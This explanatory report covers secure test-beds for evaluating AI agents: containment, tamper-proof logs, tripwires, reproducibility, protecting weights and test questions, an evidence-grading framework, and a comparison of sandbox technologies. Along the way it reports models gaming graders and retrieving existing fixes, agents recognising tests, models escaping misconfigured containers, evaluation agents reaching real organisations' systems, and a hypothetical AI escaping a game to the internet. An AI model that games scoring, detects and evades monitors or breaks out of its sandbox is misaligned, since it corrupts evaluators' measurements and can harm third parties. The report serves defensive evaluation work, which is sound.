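# Secure test-beds for evaluating AI systems of different capability levels

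## What is a secure test-bed, and why do AI systems need one?

A secure test-bed is a controlled setting for running an AI system and measuring what it does, without letting the system harm anything outside or spoil the measurement. It includes the computing environment, the tasks, the monitoring, the records, and the boundary, which is the set of limits on what the system can read, change or contact. The system under test is the AI model plus any tools and software it has for the test. The evaluator is whoever designs, runs and interprets the test, and may be the company that built the system, a government institute or an academic group.

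Security engineers use the word "sandbox" for one part of a test-bed, the restricted computing environment in which an untrusted program runs with limited access to files, memory and the network. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, instead use "AI sandbox" for the whole test-bed. Their formal description divides it into eight parts: the system being tested (U), its surroundings (E), the boundary (B), the inputs and disturbances that the experimenter can vary (C), the monitoring (M), the means of intervening (I), the evidence that the experimenter keeps (A) and the risk that remains (R).

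Their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand. Its control software (U) steers a real gripper in a model of the warehouse (E), inside a guarded work cell on a separate part of the network (B). The experimenter varies where objects lie and how late commands arrive (C), and records forces and times (M). A safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard (I). The recordings are stored with the software version and the gripper's calibration (A). Contact with people, which the stand does not reproduce, stays in R.

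### Keeping harm in and keeping the measurement true

A secure test-bed should prevent the AI system being tested from causing harm outside it and ensure that the test results are accurate. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), the founding paper on the subject, aims for both, so that researchers can safely test systems they do not fully understand and trust the results. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly human ability at most cognitive tasks.

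A setup can contain an AI system and still fail to produce results the evaluator can trust. Suppose an evaluator leaves a system running overnight on an air-gapped computer, one with no connection to any network. The system can write anywhere on the disk, including the folder that holds the logs. No data leaves the room, but in the morning the evaluator cannot tell whether the system rewrote the log. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016, and again in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), that physical disconnection does nothing to protect the test, the monitoring or the hardware.

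The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of AI benchmarks, recommends running the scoring program outside the agent's environment. An evaluator can do this and still leave the sandbox with unrestricted egress (outgoing network traffic). The score may then be accurate even while the agent sends requests to servers whose owners never agreed to take part in the test.

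Sometimes a single gap threatens both jobs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran 498 programming tasks with open internet access because the agents had to install software packages. When its staff searched the logs in 2025, they found two cases in which OpenAI's model o3 had obtained a later version of the software it was supposed to repair, which already contained someone else's repair. Those two passes measured retrieval, and the same internet access could have let harmful traffic out.

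### What an evaluator measures

A model on its own takes an input, such as text, and returns an output. A harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, and the two together make an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together, so a score measures their combined performance.

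A run is one attempt at one task. A grader, usually a program, scores the result. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, so the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Because outputs vary, evaluators do several runs of each task. An agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time (0.75³). That reliability is poor for a booking service but may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

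A capability evaluation tests what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A system that fails a task may lack the ability or may not have shown it, so evaluators use better prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation.

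A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Researchers have measured propensities much less than capabilities, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a proper formal model. In the standard model of a capability, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for a task. The paper's method therefore gives each task a lower and an upper limit. For example, an agent whose risk aversion is below the lower limit acts rashly, and one above the upper limit never acts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies further test material for this method.

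Capability and propensity evaluations have different security requirements. In a capability evaluation, the system should try as hard as it can, so the test-bed's boundary has to withstand its full effort. A propensity evaluation gives the system a believable opportunity to misbehave, and the evaluator has to make sure that any misbehavior has no effect outside the test-bed.

### Benchmarks, simulators, cyber ranges and regulatory sandboxes

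A test-bed is different from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets people compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark in the CAISI case, consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and its grader runs each project's own tests on the fix. The same benchmark can run with or without internet access, and that choice is part of the test-bed rather than the benchmark.

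A simulator models some piece of the world. CARLA models urban driving, so a developer can find out how a driving system fails without putting a car on the road. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attack and defence. SCEPTRE, for example, emulates the networks of industrial plants. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and may involve no technical isolation. Under the EU AI Act, a provider can use one to develop and test a system under a public authority's supervision. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation in a sandbox for technical validation. A test-bed may include a benchmark, a simulator or a cyber range, and a company may operate it inside a regulatory sandbox, but none of these alone does both of a test-bed's jobs.

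### Why an AI agent is not ordinary untrusted software

Security engineers have long run programs they don't trust. An ordinary untrusted program follows the steps its author wrote, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on what it finds, and its training or instructions push it towards a high score. The test's designers therefore cannot list in advance what it will try.

Babcock and colleagues explained this by imagining a very capable system whose only objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It starts with running and jumping. To do better, it explores everything else the game allows, including effects that a programmer would call bugs. The system has no reason to distinguish bugs from intended features, because both are as much a part of the game's world as electricity is of ours. If a bug raises the score, using it is a good move.

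Human players have used bugs in Mario games to skip levels, jump straight to the victory screen and even make the console run their own code. A player who can run code can set the score to the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field, 2³¹ − 1, or a little over two billion. Some research software copies the score from the console's memory into a wider number format before passing it to the AI system, so a system that got out of the simulated console and into the software around it could report a far higher score. It would then have broken out of two restricted environments, the game and the simulated console, and raised its score enormously each time. Because the system runs on a server, it might next discover the internet and find other games of Mario with low scores there.

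Nothing in this story requires malice. The measurement fails long before any harm spreads outside the game, because the system is still inside it when it reaches a score of two billion, and that score doesn't measure how well it plays Mario. The final step is the weakest, since a system that only maximizes its own score has no evident reason to improve other people's games. Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that the result could be harmless.

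The earlier steps now have real counterparts. On CVE-Bench, a set of security tasks, an agent must attack a server through one particular known flaw, and the grader checks for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. CAISI found that several models had produced the effect without using that flaw. Their solutions passed because the grader's rule was looser than the evaluator intended. Such successes were fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. On Cybench, another security benchmark, all 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task without solving the problem, and none succeeded. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI cautions that its log search may have missed cases.

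AI systems sometimes find good solutions that a test's designers did not foresee. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole in the rules and got the customer a better result than the designers had thought possible, but the grader marked it as a failure. The same ability to search for solutions can also lead a model to find a way around the test, and evaluators cannot easily prevent this without also preventing clever solutions.

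In security testing, evaluators cannot separate the ability they want to measure from the ability to break out of the test-bed, because both involve finding weaknesses. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is a carefully vetted cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux machine, the machine may be easier to break. The test failures that developers disclosed from July 2026 onwards strengthened this argument considerably.

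An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, which began to recognise the test after processing some 30 million tokens (fragments of text) and searched online for the benchmark's specification. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) point to research in which simple statistical detectors could use a model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones. They rightly call such evidence preliminary, since most of it comes from controlled experiments. They argue that if a system can observe the conditions of its test, those conditions become part of its input and its behaviour may change with them, whether the cause lies in its training, prompt or harness. This argument does not depend on machines having intentions.

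### From confinement to containment

The problem is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program could harm the customer by failing to work as advertised, which would leave wrong outputs as evidence, or by leaking the data to its owner, generally without any sign. Lampson focused on the leaks, some of which used covert channels, meaning features that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could vary how hard it worked the computer, and another program could read the message in the machine's changing speed. Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged this rule quite impractical.

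In AI testing, even the visible half of Lampson's problem, a wrong output, is hard to detect. Lampson's customer could recognise a wrong output, but an evaluator measuring a system's capability does not know what the correct score would be, and so cannot tell from a score alone whether it is false.

The next precedent came from malware analysis, in which analysts run suspect programs in sandboxes to watch what they do. Malware writers responded with programs that look for traces of the analyst's equipment and crash, stall or imitate harmless software if they find any. Aonzo and colleagues conclude from decades of this contest that a program may appear harmless only because it is being run in a sandbox, but they make clear that they are not calling AI agents malware. In 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had already named malware containment as the closest well-studied problem to AI containment,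 though its requirements are significantly different.

Earlier writers on confining AI had mostly assumed a superintelligence and proposed measures too burdensome for a competitive project. The 2016 paper asked whether less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk. In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues widened the aim to sandboxing software for "intelligent programs of all levels". They regarded containment as a temporary tool for testing and developing systems until those systems had more robust safety properties of their own. They reported that essentially no work existed on stopping an AI from tampering with data or breaking out to the internet.

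The whole subject was speculative at that time. The 2016 paper acknowledged that a system capable enough to worry about could be many decades away. Ten years later, Singh and colleagues describe testing in bounded environments as routine, and evaluators find agents in their logs that exploit a grader or notice a test. Other parts of the early papers are still conjecture, including a superintelligence that talks its keepers into releasing it and an agent that gets all the way from a video game to the internet in pursuit of points.

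Consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge, according to CAISI's call for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists the containment of evaluations first among its open research problems. It calls for a written argument for each setup that states the tools, privileges, permitted egress and assumed threat, along with a measured or justified limit on the chance of escape. According to the paper, the components for such an argument exist for narrow settings, but not for an agent with an open-ended set of tools.

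## What must a test-bed guarantee?

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for an AI container, their term for the software that encloses a system during a test. No software available that year met all six. The requirements protect the assumption that the system works like a series of pure, deterministic function calls, and each rules out one way a real system can depart from it. A pure function takes an input and returns an output without reading or changing anything else, and a deterministic one always returns the same output for the same input. If a system worked this way, an evaluator could control everything that went in, see everything that came out and repeat any test at will.

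### Unintended channels

An evaluator should know every channel through which the system can receive or send information. Cutting off the internet closes the most obvious one, but Babcock and colleagues also worried about radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that remain on a disk, and information that a system stores in one test and reads in the next. A system could use an overlooked channel to affect the outside world or find the answers to the test. It could also misuse a permitted channel. For example, a system that is allowed to output images could hide messages in them, or produce an image that exploits a bug in the program that displays it.

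Evaluators can list the permitted channels and test each one, but they cannot show that no others exist. In a typical agent test, the model runs on a cluster of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) while its tools run in a separate sandbox, so both need to be secured. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues expected GPU clusters to be hard to secure because the common sandboxing tools were not designed for many connected machines, and because GPU drivers are very complicated and have direct access to the hardware. Every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

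### Logs that the system cannot edit

When a programmer inspects a system, the screen should show the computation that took place, and the system should be unable to alter the display. Otherwise a system that failed a test could make the failure look like a pass. Ordinary debugging tools are a weak point because their designers did not expect the program under inspection to be malicious.

Evaluators can now meet much of this requirement by logging every tool call from outside the sandbox and keeping the log where the system cannot write. They can also store a hash of the log, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. A matching hash shows that nobody has edited the log since the hash was stored, but the log may still be incomplete. Singh and colleagues warn about logs that omit the one variable needed to explain a failure.

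Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is useful evidence, but it does not meet the 2016 standard because it is an output of the model rather than a direct record of its computation.

### Checks that can stop a run

A tripwire is a check that halts the test if the system does something it should not. Without one, evaluators may learn of an escape only afterwards, from the logs. Babcock and colleagues distinguished technical tripwires, which detect events such as code running in the wrong place, from semantic tripwires, which detect things such as a plan to deceive the developers. They thought it was too early to design the contents of semantic tripwires. A tripwire that detects intrusions also stops the system from building on partial progress from failed attempts.

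The system should not be able to remove its tripwires, and evaluators can prevent this by running the monitor outside the sandbox. They also need a way to stop a run that doesn't depend on the system's own command channel. Singh and colleagues describe a stop command stuck in a blocked queue with a robot's other commands. Killing a software agent's program may not be enough if a password or access token it obtained still works, so the evaluator has to cancel those too.

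The 2016 paper also required that the system be unable to study its tripwires in detail, and this has become harder to ensure. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues considered it feasible to hide such information because researchers control everything a contained system learns from. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the manuals for common monitoring software. People can also defeat a tripwire themselves by switching it off after too many false alarms.

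### Reproducibility

An evaluator who sees a system do something alarming should be able to rerun the test with more instruments and see the same behaviour. Without this reproducibility, evaluators would struggle to tell a rare behaviour from a fault in the equipment. The 2016 requirement was that all randomness come from an explicit seed, a starting number from which a program generates the same "random" sequence each time.

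Language models do not meet this requirement by default. A model writes one token at a time by scoring every possible next token and picking one partly at random. Fixing the seed makes the random choice repeatable, and setting the "temperature" to zero removes it, so the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Even then, the same prompt can produce different text because the scores vary slightly between runs.

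The variation starts with rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds back down, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A GPU can add in the same order every time it gets the same work, so rounding alone would not make the outputs differ. But a server processes requests from many users in batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, drawing on work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, that a change in batch size can change the order of addition. The resulting rounding differences may flip the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

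Such flips are uncommon. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's models, in which the outputs diverged only occasionally and at a few positions. This may hardly matter for a short answer, but an agent makes many decisions in a row, and one different token can change a command and then the rest of the run.

Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that batch size no longer affected them, and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an overhead of about 61.5 per cent. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from these results that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering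 problem. Storing numbers more precisely also helps. In the experiments of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit numbers largely removed the errors from limited precision. With 16-bit numbers, the variation generally grew when the researchers used four GPUs instead of two.

An outside evaluator who reaches a model through the developer's public interface cannot apply either remedy. Even a deterministic model will behave differently if a web page or software package has changed since the last run. The evaluator can instead repeat each task often enough to measure the variation, and record every model output and environment response so that others can replay the run.

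### Reset and isolation between tests

After a test, the evaluator should be able to return the hardware to its original state. A leftover file could change the result of the next test. In the worst case, a system could hide a copy of itself in firmware, the low-level software inside a device, and survive the deletion of everything else. Resetting the software is now easy, because evaluators can discard a sandbox and build a new one from a stored image. Resetting firmware is harder, especially on rented machines, where the evaluator has to rely on the cloud provider. Resetting the sandbox also can't undo changes the system made to accounts or servers outside it.

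Tests that share hardware or run at the same time should also be unable to exchange information, because a leak between tests can badly distort a score. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, and the evaluator runs it ten times in a row. Isolated runs would produce two successes on average. If the first successful run leaves the answer in a shared folder and every later run copies it, the average rises to about 6.4.

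Perfect isolation is difficult in a shared cluster. Singh and colleagues recommend dedicated hardware for sensitive runs, because customers may be unable to see how a cloud provider separates them from each other or what leaks through the hardware. Batching also makes tests slightly dependent on each other, since the load from one run can change the numerical results of another.

### Harm going out and theft coming in

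The six requirements mainly concern what the system under test might do, but outsiders and the evaluator's own staff are threats too. It helps to sort all these threats by direction into harm going out of the test-bed, attempts to get in and steal from it, and corruption of the evidence.

Harm that escapes a test-bed falls on third parties. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* examines two sets of incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. A restricted network connection failed to contain an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, which reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models reached real organisations' systems from a test environment that had live internet access, although the prompt described it as offline. The review treats both accounts as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the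 incidents. It adds human responsibilities to the 2016 list, recommending that evaluators test every outbound network path before a run and decide in advance who can pause the run and who will notify anyone affected.

Attackers may try to steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rated threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much the threat depends on intent. Theft of weights by a state intelligence service is at the top of both scales, and an access key published by accident is at the bottom of both. A disgruntled contractor has few resources but a strong motive. Evaluators therefore need to defend against sophisticated attackers and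 also take ordinary care with passwords and shared test environments.

The test questions and answers need protection too, because a developer that obtains them may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its next model could then pass from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had trained on leaked benchmark data. It cites another that found leaks inflate scores more when more material leaks and when the model is larger.

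When an outsider tests a private model, it is hard to protect both the weights and the questions. The developer can read any questions sent to its servers, but if it hands over the weights instead, the evaluator could leak them. Trask and colleagues put both inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip produces a signed hash of the software in the enclave, and each side sends in its weights or questions only after checking that the hash matches the software it agreed to. Either side may also keep parts of its own code secret, but those parts can use only approved functions that cannot send data out. At the end, the evaluator receives summary results and the enclave shuts down.

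*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and public biology questions as stand-ins for secret material. In the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues used real secrets, testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate and on private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. The pilot partly answers a doubt Tlaie and Farrell raised in 2025 about whether such enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

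Both sides must still trust that the chip maker and the cloud provider will not work together against them, and that nobody extracts the secret keys inside the chip. An enclave keeps each organisation's secrets from the other, but it does little about other dangers in a test, such as an agent with internet access harming third parties. Secrecy also makes a test hard for outsiders to repeat, because they cannot see the questions.

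### Corrupted evidence

A test can lead to wrong conclusions even if nothing escapes and nobody steals anything. A supplier might provide a faulty simulator component, so that the test differs from the one described in the report. An employee might edit a log, or report only the successful runs. Singh and colleagues also include the manager who treats a narrow test as proof that a product is safe, even though every record may be genuine.

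Their framework is designed to expose such errors. A reviewer can check each component of the test-bed model introduced earlier, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Unintended channels and leaks between tests are failures of the boundary, B. Tripwires combine monitoring, M, with a means of intervening, I. The stored evidence, A, includes the logs and must describe the system, U, its environment, E, and the inputs drawn from C in enough detail for someone to repeat the run. The remaining risk, R, includes any danger that the controls do not remove.

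The framework separates a test result from a deployment claim. A test result shows that the system had some property in the scenarios the evaluators ran. A deployment claim, which Singh and colleagues call D, is about what the system will do in use. To infer the deployment claim from the test result, a reviewer needs assumptions about how realistic the test was, which cases it covered, what the monitors could observe, how well the controls contained harm, whether the results transfer to the real setting, and who reviewed the evidence.

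### The weakest-link rule

To judge the support for a deployment claim, Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions. Five are general:

- how faithfully the test reproduces the sensors and surroundings;
- how far the experimenter can vary the conditions;
- observability, or how much the records capture;
- containment;
- reproducibility.

Seven more guarantees concern realism and integration, including timing, networks, deliberate attacks and faults, and evidence that results transfer to the real world. The other three cover scale, openness to audit, and governance records. Several matter only for robots and industrial equipment.

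Each dimension receives a grade of Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. Containment, for example, is Strong only if someone has tested the boundary and the means of intervening. If the evidence is too unclear to grade, it counts as Absent. The reviewer then picks out the dimensions that the claim cannot do without, Rel(D), and takes the lowest grade among them:

L(D) = the minimum of e(d), for every dimension d in Rel(D)

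Here e(d) is the grade for one dimension, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can receive. Only better evidence on the lowest-graded dimension can raise this cap, and if several dimensions tie for lowest, all of them have to improve.

One of the paper's worked examples considers the claim that an agent can safely use people's real accounts because it succeeds at tasks in WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of websites, and ToolSandbox, a collection of simulated tools. The records are complete and the tasks are fixed, so observability and reproducibility can be Strong. If the tests left out malicious instructions hidden in web pages and actions that cannot be undone, the evidence about attacks and real consequences is Weak. Nothing in the test shows that permission controls would restrain the agent on a real account, so containment and support for the whole claim are both Absent. The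 evidence does support the narrower claim that the agent completed the tasks with the simulated tools it had.

A hypothetical example shows how the cap can change. An online shop tests an agent on 500 ordinary refund requests in a copy of its website, and the agent handles 480 correctly. The shop wants to claim that the agent can deal with real customers without giving refunds to people who are not entitled to them. An adviser grades the five dimensions required for this claim, and the shop then tests the agent on 200 realistic fraud attempts.

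| Necessary dimension | Evidence | First grade | Grade after fraud tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Full record of messages and payments | Strong | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Fixed website, but the model may change | Moderate | Moderate |
| Containment | Payment limits documented but not fully tested | Moderate | Moderate |
| Attacks | At first, only a few crude fraud attempts | Weak | Strong |
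| Transfer to real use | Comparison with one month of past requests | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Cap on the claim** | | **Weak** | **Moderate** |

Another 50,000 ordinary requests would not have changed the cap before the fraud tests. Now that the tests are done, the shop has to improve all three Moderate grades to reach Strong. The grades describe the quality of the evidence, so the shop would have had strong evidence against its claim if the agent had paid most of the fraudsters.

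### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule can be too strict when one safeguard makes up for another. Suppose the shop's payment software refuses any refund without a matching purchase and a returned parcel in the warehouse records. The agent may be easy to fool, but it can no longer pay most fraudsters. Singh and colleagues allow for this by treating the agent and the payment check together as a new system with a new claim. That claim needs separate evidence that the check works. If the agent can edit the warehouse records, the shop still relies on the agent to prevent fraud.

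The rule has a more serious problem with backup safeguards. Suppose two guards each stop 90 per cent of bad payments and fail independently, so together they stop 99 per cent. A reviewer who counts both as necessary gives no credit for the combination. A reviewer who follows the definition of Rel(D) literally leaves both out, because the failure of either one alone would not defeat the claim, so neither affects the result even if nobody has tested them. The sensible solution is to grade the two guards together, but the formula does not specify how.

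The rule is too lenient when small doubts add up. Suppose that each Strong assumption in the refund case has a 99 per cent chance of being true, each Moderate one has a 90 per cent chance, and they are independent. After the fraud tests, the chance that all five are true is 0.99² × 0.9³, or about 71 per cent, well below the 90 per cent for any Moderate assumption alone. Singh and colleagues say that their cap is not a probability of safety, and that Strong grades on every dimension would not prove a claim.

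A dimension missing from the list cannot lower the cap. None of the fifteen covers elicitation, for example, so an evaluator could give a system one poor prompt, claim that it is unable to break into a server, and still earn Strong grades for the records, the containment and the server's realism.

A narrow enough claim can also leave out containment. The claim that an agent solved 40 tasks may be accurate even if the agent attacked someone else's computer along the way. Singh and colleagues say that narrowing a claim does not justify removing a dimension that matters for safety, but a reviewer who checks only whether the claim is true could miss the attack. It is safer to require containment for every test, whatever the evaluator hopes to claim afterwards.

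Much therefore depends on who chooses the claim, the necessary dimensions and the grades. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in their paper's comparison of test environments themselves, using written criteria and published sources. They used words because numbers would look more precise than the evidence usually supports. They base the choice of dimensions on technical standards and a hazard analysis, and they ask the reviewer to state the judgement openly where no standard settles the matter.

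A developer that makes all three choices about its own product has an incentive to be generous. The incentive is especially strong when there is only one Weak grade, because raising it is enough to lift the cap. Fixing the claim and its necessary dimensions before the test would leave the developer less room to be generous, and using an independent grader would leave even less. But an outside grader needs access to the system and the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes ways to provide this access with limited loss of security, and acknowledges a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

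## How is an AI system kept inside its test environment?

Evaluators keep an AI system inside its test environment by putting barriers between the system and the host, the computer that runs the environment. The barriers differ mainly in how much of the host they share with the system. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs request access to these resources through system calls. A program that exploits a bug in the host's kernel can often take over the whole machine, so an untrusted program should have access to as little of that kernel as possible.

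The model usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in August 2025, describes how this works in Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect receives the request outside the sandbox, sends the command in and returns the output to the model. An agent that wrecks its sandbox therefore damages neither the model nor Inspect. But Inspect still has to read whatever comes out of the sandbox, and the institute is considering how to protect Inspect from agents that try to attack it from inside the sandbox.

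### Limits on tools

The simplest barrier is to withhold tools. A model that can only search a fixed collection of documents cannot run a program. This doesn't slow the evaluation, but the evaluator can't measure anything that needs the missing tool. The remaining tools may also be less isolated from the host than they seem. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, tool calls run in Inspect's main process, and the sandbox isolates only the work that a tool sends to it, such as shell commands. A carelessly written tool can therefore act on the host directly.

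Limiting an agent's tools does little once it has a shell, because a shell can run any program on the machine. Blocking particular commands doesn't help much, since a different program can often get the same result. Written instructions are weaker still. A prompt telling the model to leave a folder alone enforces nothing, and later text can override it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare tools to system calls in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, and the software that runs the agent to a kernel, which enforces rules whatever a program requests. In all four open-source agents they tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

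Asking a person to approve each action is an unreliable barrier. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved about 93 per cent of its requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

### Process restrictions

An operating system can restrict a running program and everything it starts by blocking certain system calls, hiding files or cutting off the network. The program still runs on the host's kernel and can use any host files that aren't hidden.

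Process restrictions are fast and can be convenient. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one agent that relies on the operating system for isolation and so avoids the overhead of running containers. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside such a sandbox, requests for permission fell by 84 per cent. The sandbox confined writing to the project folder and turned the network off by default, but it still let the agent read files elsewhere on the machine. That may be acceptable for a programmer's assistant, but in a test the agent could read the answers if they were on the same disk.

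### Containers

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine's processes and network. Containers are popular for running large numbers of tests because they start quickly and are easy to copy and discard. But they share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that an ordinary program can trigger is still a danger when the program runs in a container.

Singh and colleagues point out that a container's isolation also depends on how the host is configured and where the container's image came from. In 2026, AISI found that advanced models, when asked to, could often escape containers with common configuration mistakes.

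### User-space kernels

A user-space kernel is a program that stands between a container and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. Google's gVisor is the main example, and Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs on the company's website.

gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, and programs that need a function it doesn't support will fail. An evaluator should check for such failures before the test, or they may be mistaken for a lack of ability in the model. The remaining dangers are bugs in gVisor's user-space kernel and in the part of the host's kernel it still uses.

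### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and gives an attacker less to work with. A program that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the monitor, the host software that runs the virtual machine. The virtual machine and the host share the processor, the monitor and any folder the evaluator has made available to both. Two virtual machines on the same chip may also share a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

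Running agents in virtual machines is becoming common. Docker's *Isolation layers*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a separate microVM for each agent. A virtual machine takes longer to start than a process sandbox and needs memory for a second operating system.

Running an agent inside a virtual machine can also make faults harder to deal with. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. The company then moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside, as Inspect does. Customers also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Evaluators have the same problem, so they need to plan how to record what happens there.

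Convenience is harder to measure than speed. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM for coding agents on Macs, checks whether each sandbox has a built-in way to do certain practical tasks. For example, a sandbox fails the check for blocking the network if users must change the host's firewall themselves. But a sandbox passes even if its built-in method is very awkward, and the paper concedes that this measures what a sandbox can do rather than how usable it is.

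### Separate hardware and physical disconnection

Running the sandbox on a separate computer removes the shared kernel, monitor and processor. The computer may still share a network, storage and remote-management equipment with others, and its administrators may use the same passwords elsewhere. Preparing one physical machine takes as long as starting a hundred containers, so this option is too slow and expensive for most large tests.

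Physical disconnection also removes the network, but the model's weights and the GPU cluster that runs them must then be on the isolated side, because a sandbox linked to a model elsewhere is not disconnected. For the largest models, most outside evaluators have neither the weights nor the cluster. People also have to carry software in and results out, and the disks they use become a channel between the isolated system and the outside.

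### A comparison of five sandboxes

Some of the differences between containers, user-space kernels and microVMs can be measured. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products at their default settings on the same Linux machine: one based on containers, one on a user-space kernel (gVisor) and three on microVMs. They assumed an operator who runs untrusted code on trusted equipment that is not shared with other customers.

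In their comparison, Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the kernel was reachable, what information about the host leaked into the sandbox, and whether an operator could add further protections. They also reviewed published vulnerabilities, how quickly fixes reached each product, and public fuzzing, which means feeding software many unusual inputs to find bugs.

| Measure | Container (1 product) | User-space kernel (1 product) | MicroVM (3 products) |
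|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks about the host, out of 28 checks | 10 | 2 | 0, 0 and 1 |
| Risky kernel features within reach, out of 14 | 11 | 5 | 7, 11 and 12 |
| Extra protections the operator could not add, out of 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Published engine vulnerabilities in two years | 4 | 3 | 4 in total |
| Of these, actual or potential escapes | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Continuous public fuzzing of the engine | Limited | Yes | None |

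What leaks depends closely on the design. A container exposes much of the real machine to the program, including, in this product, the serial numbers of the machine's disks. The count of reachable kernel features is less informative, because in a container these features belong to the host's kernel, while in a microVM most of them belong to the microVM's own kernel. A count of 11 therefore does not mean the same thing in both.

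The small number of engine vulnerabilities can also be misleading. Researchers published about 3,500 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the same two years, and a container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program can trigger. One of the three microVM engines had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no public fuzzing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking on this measure because nobody may have looked hard enough for them.

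Maintenance made a surprisingly large difference. Engine developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a problem. But two of the microVM products had kept the same default engine version for 399 and 471 days, so they missed fixes for serious flaws. The container product had the weakest isolation but received its fixes promptly.

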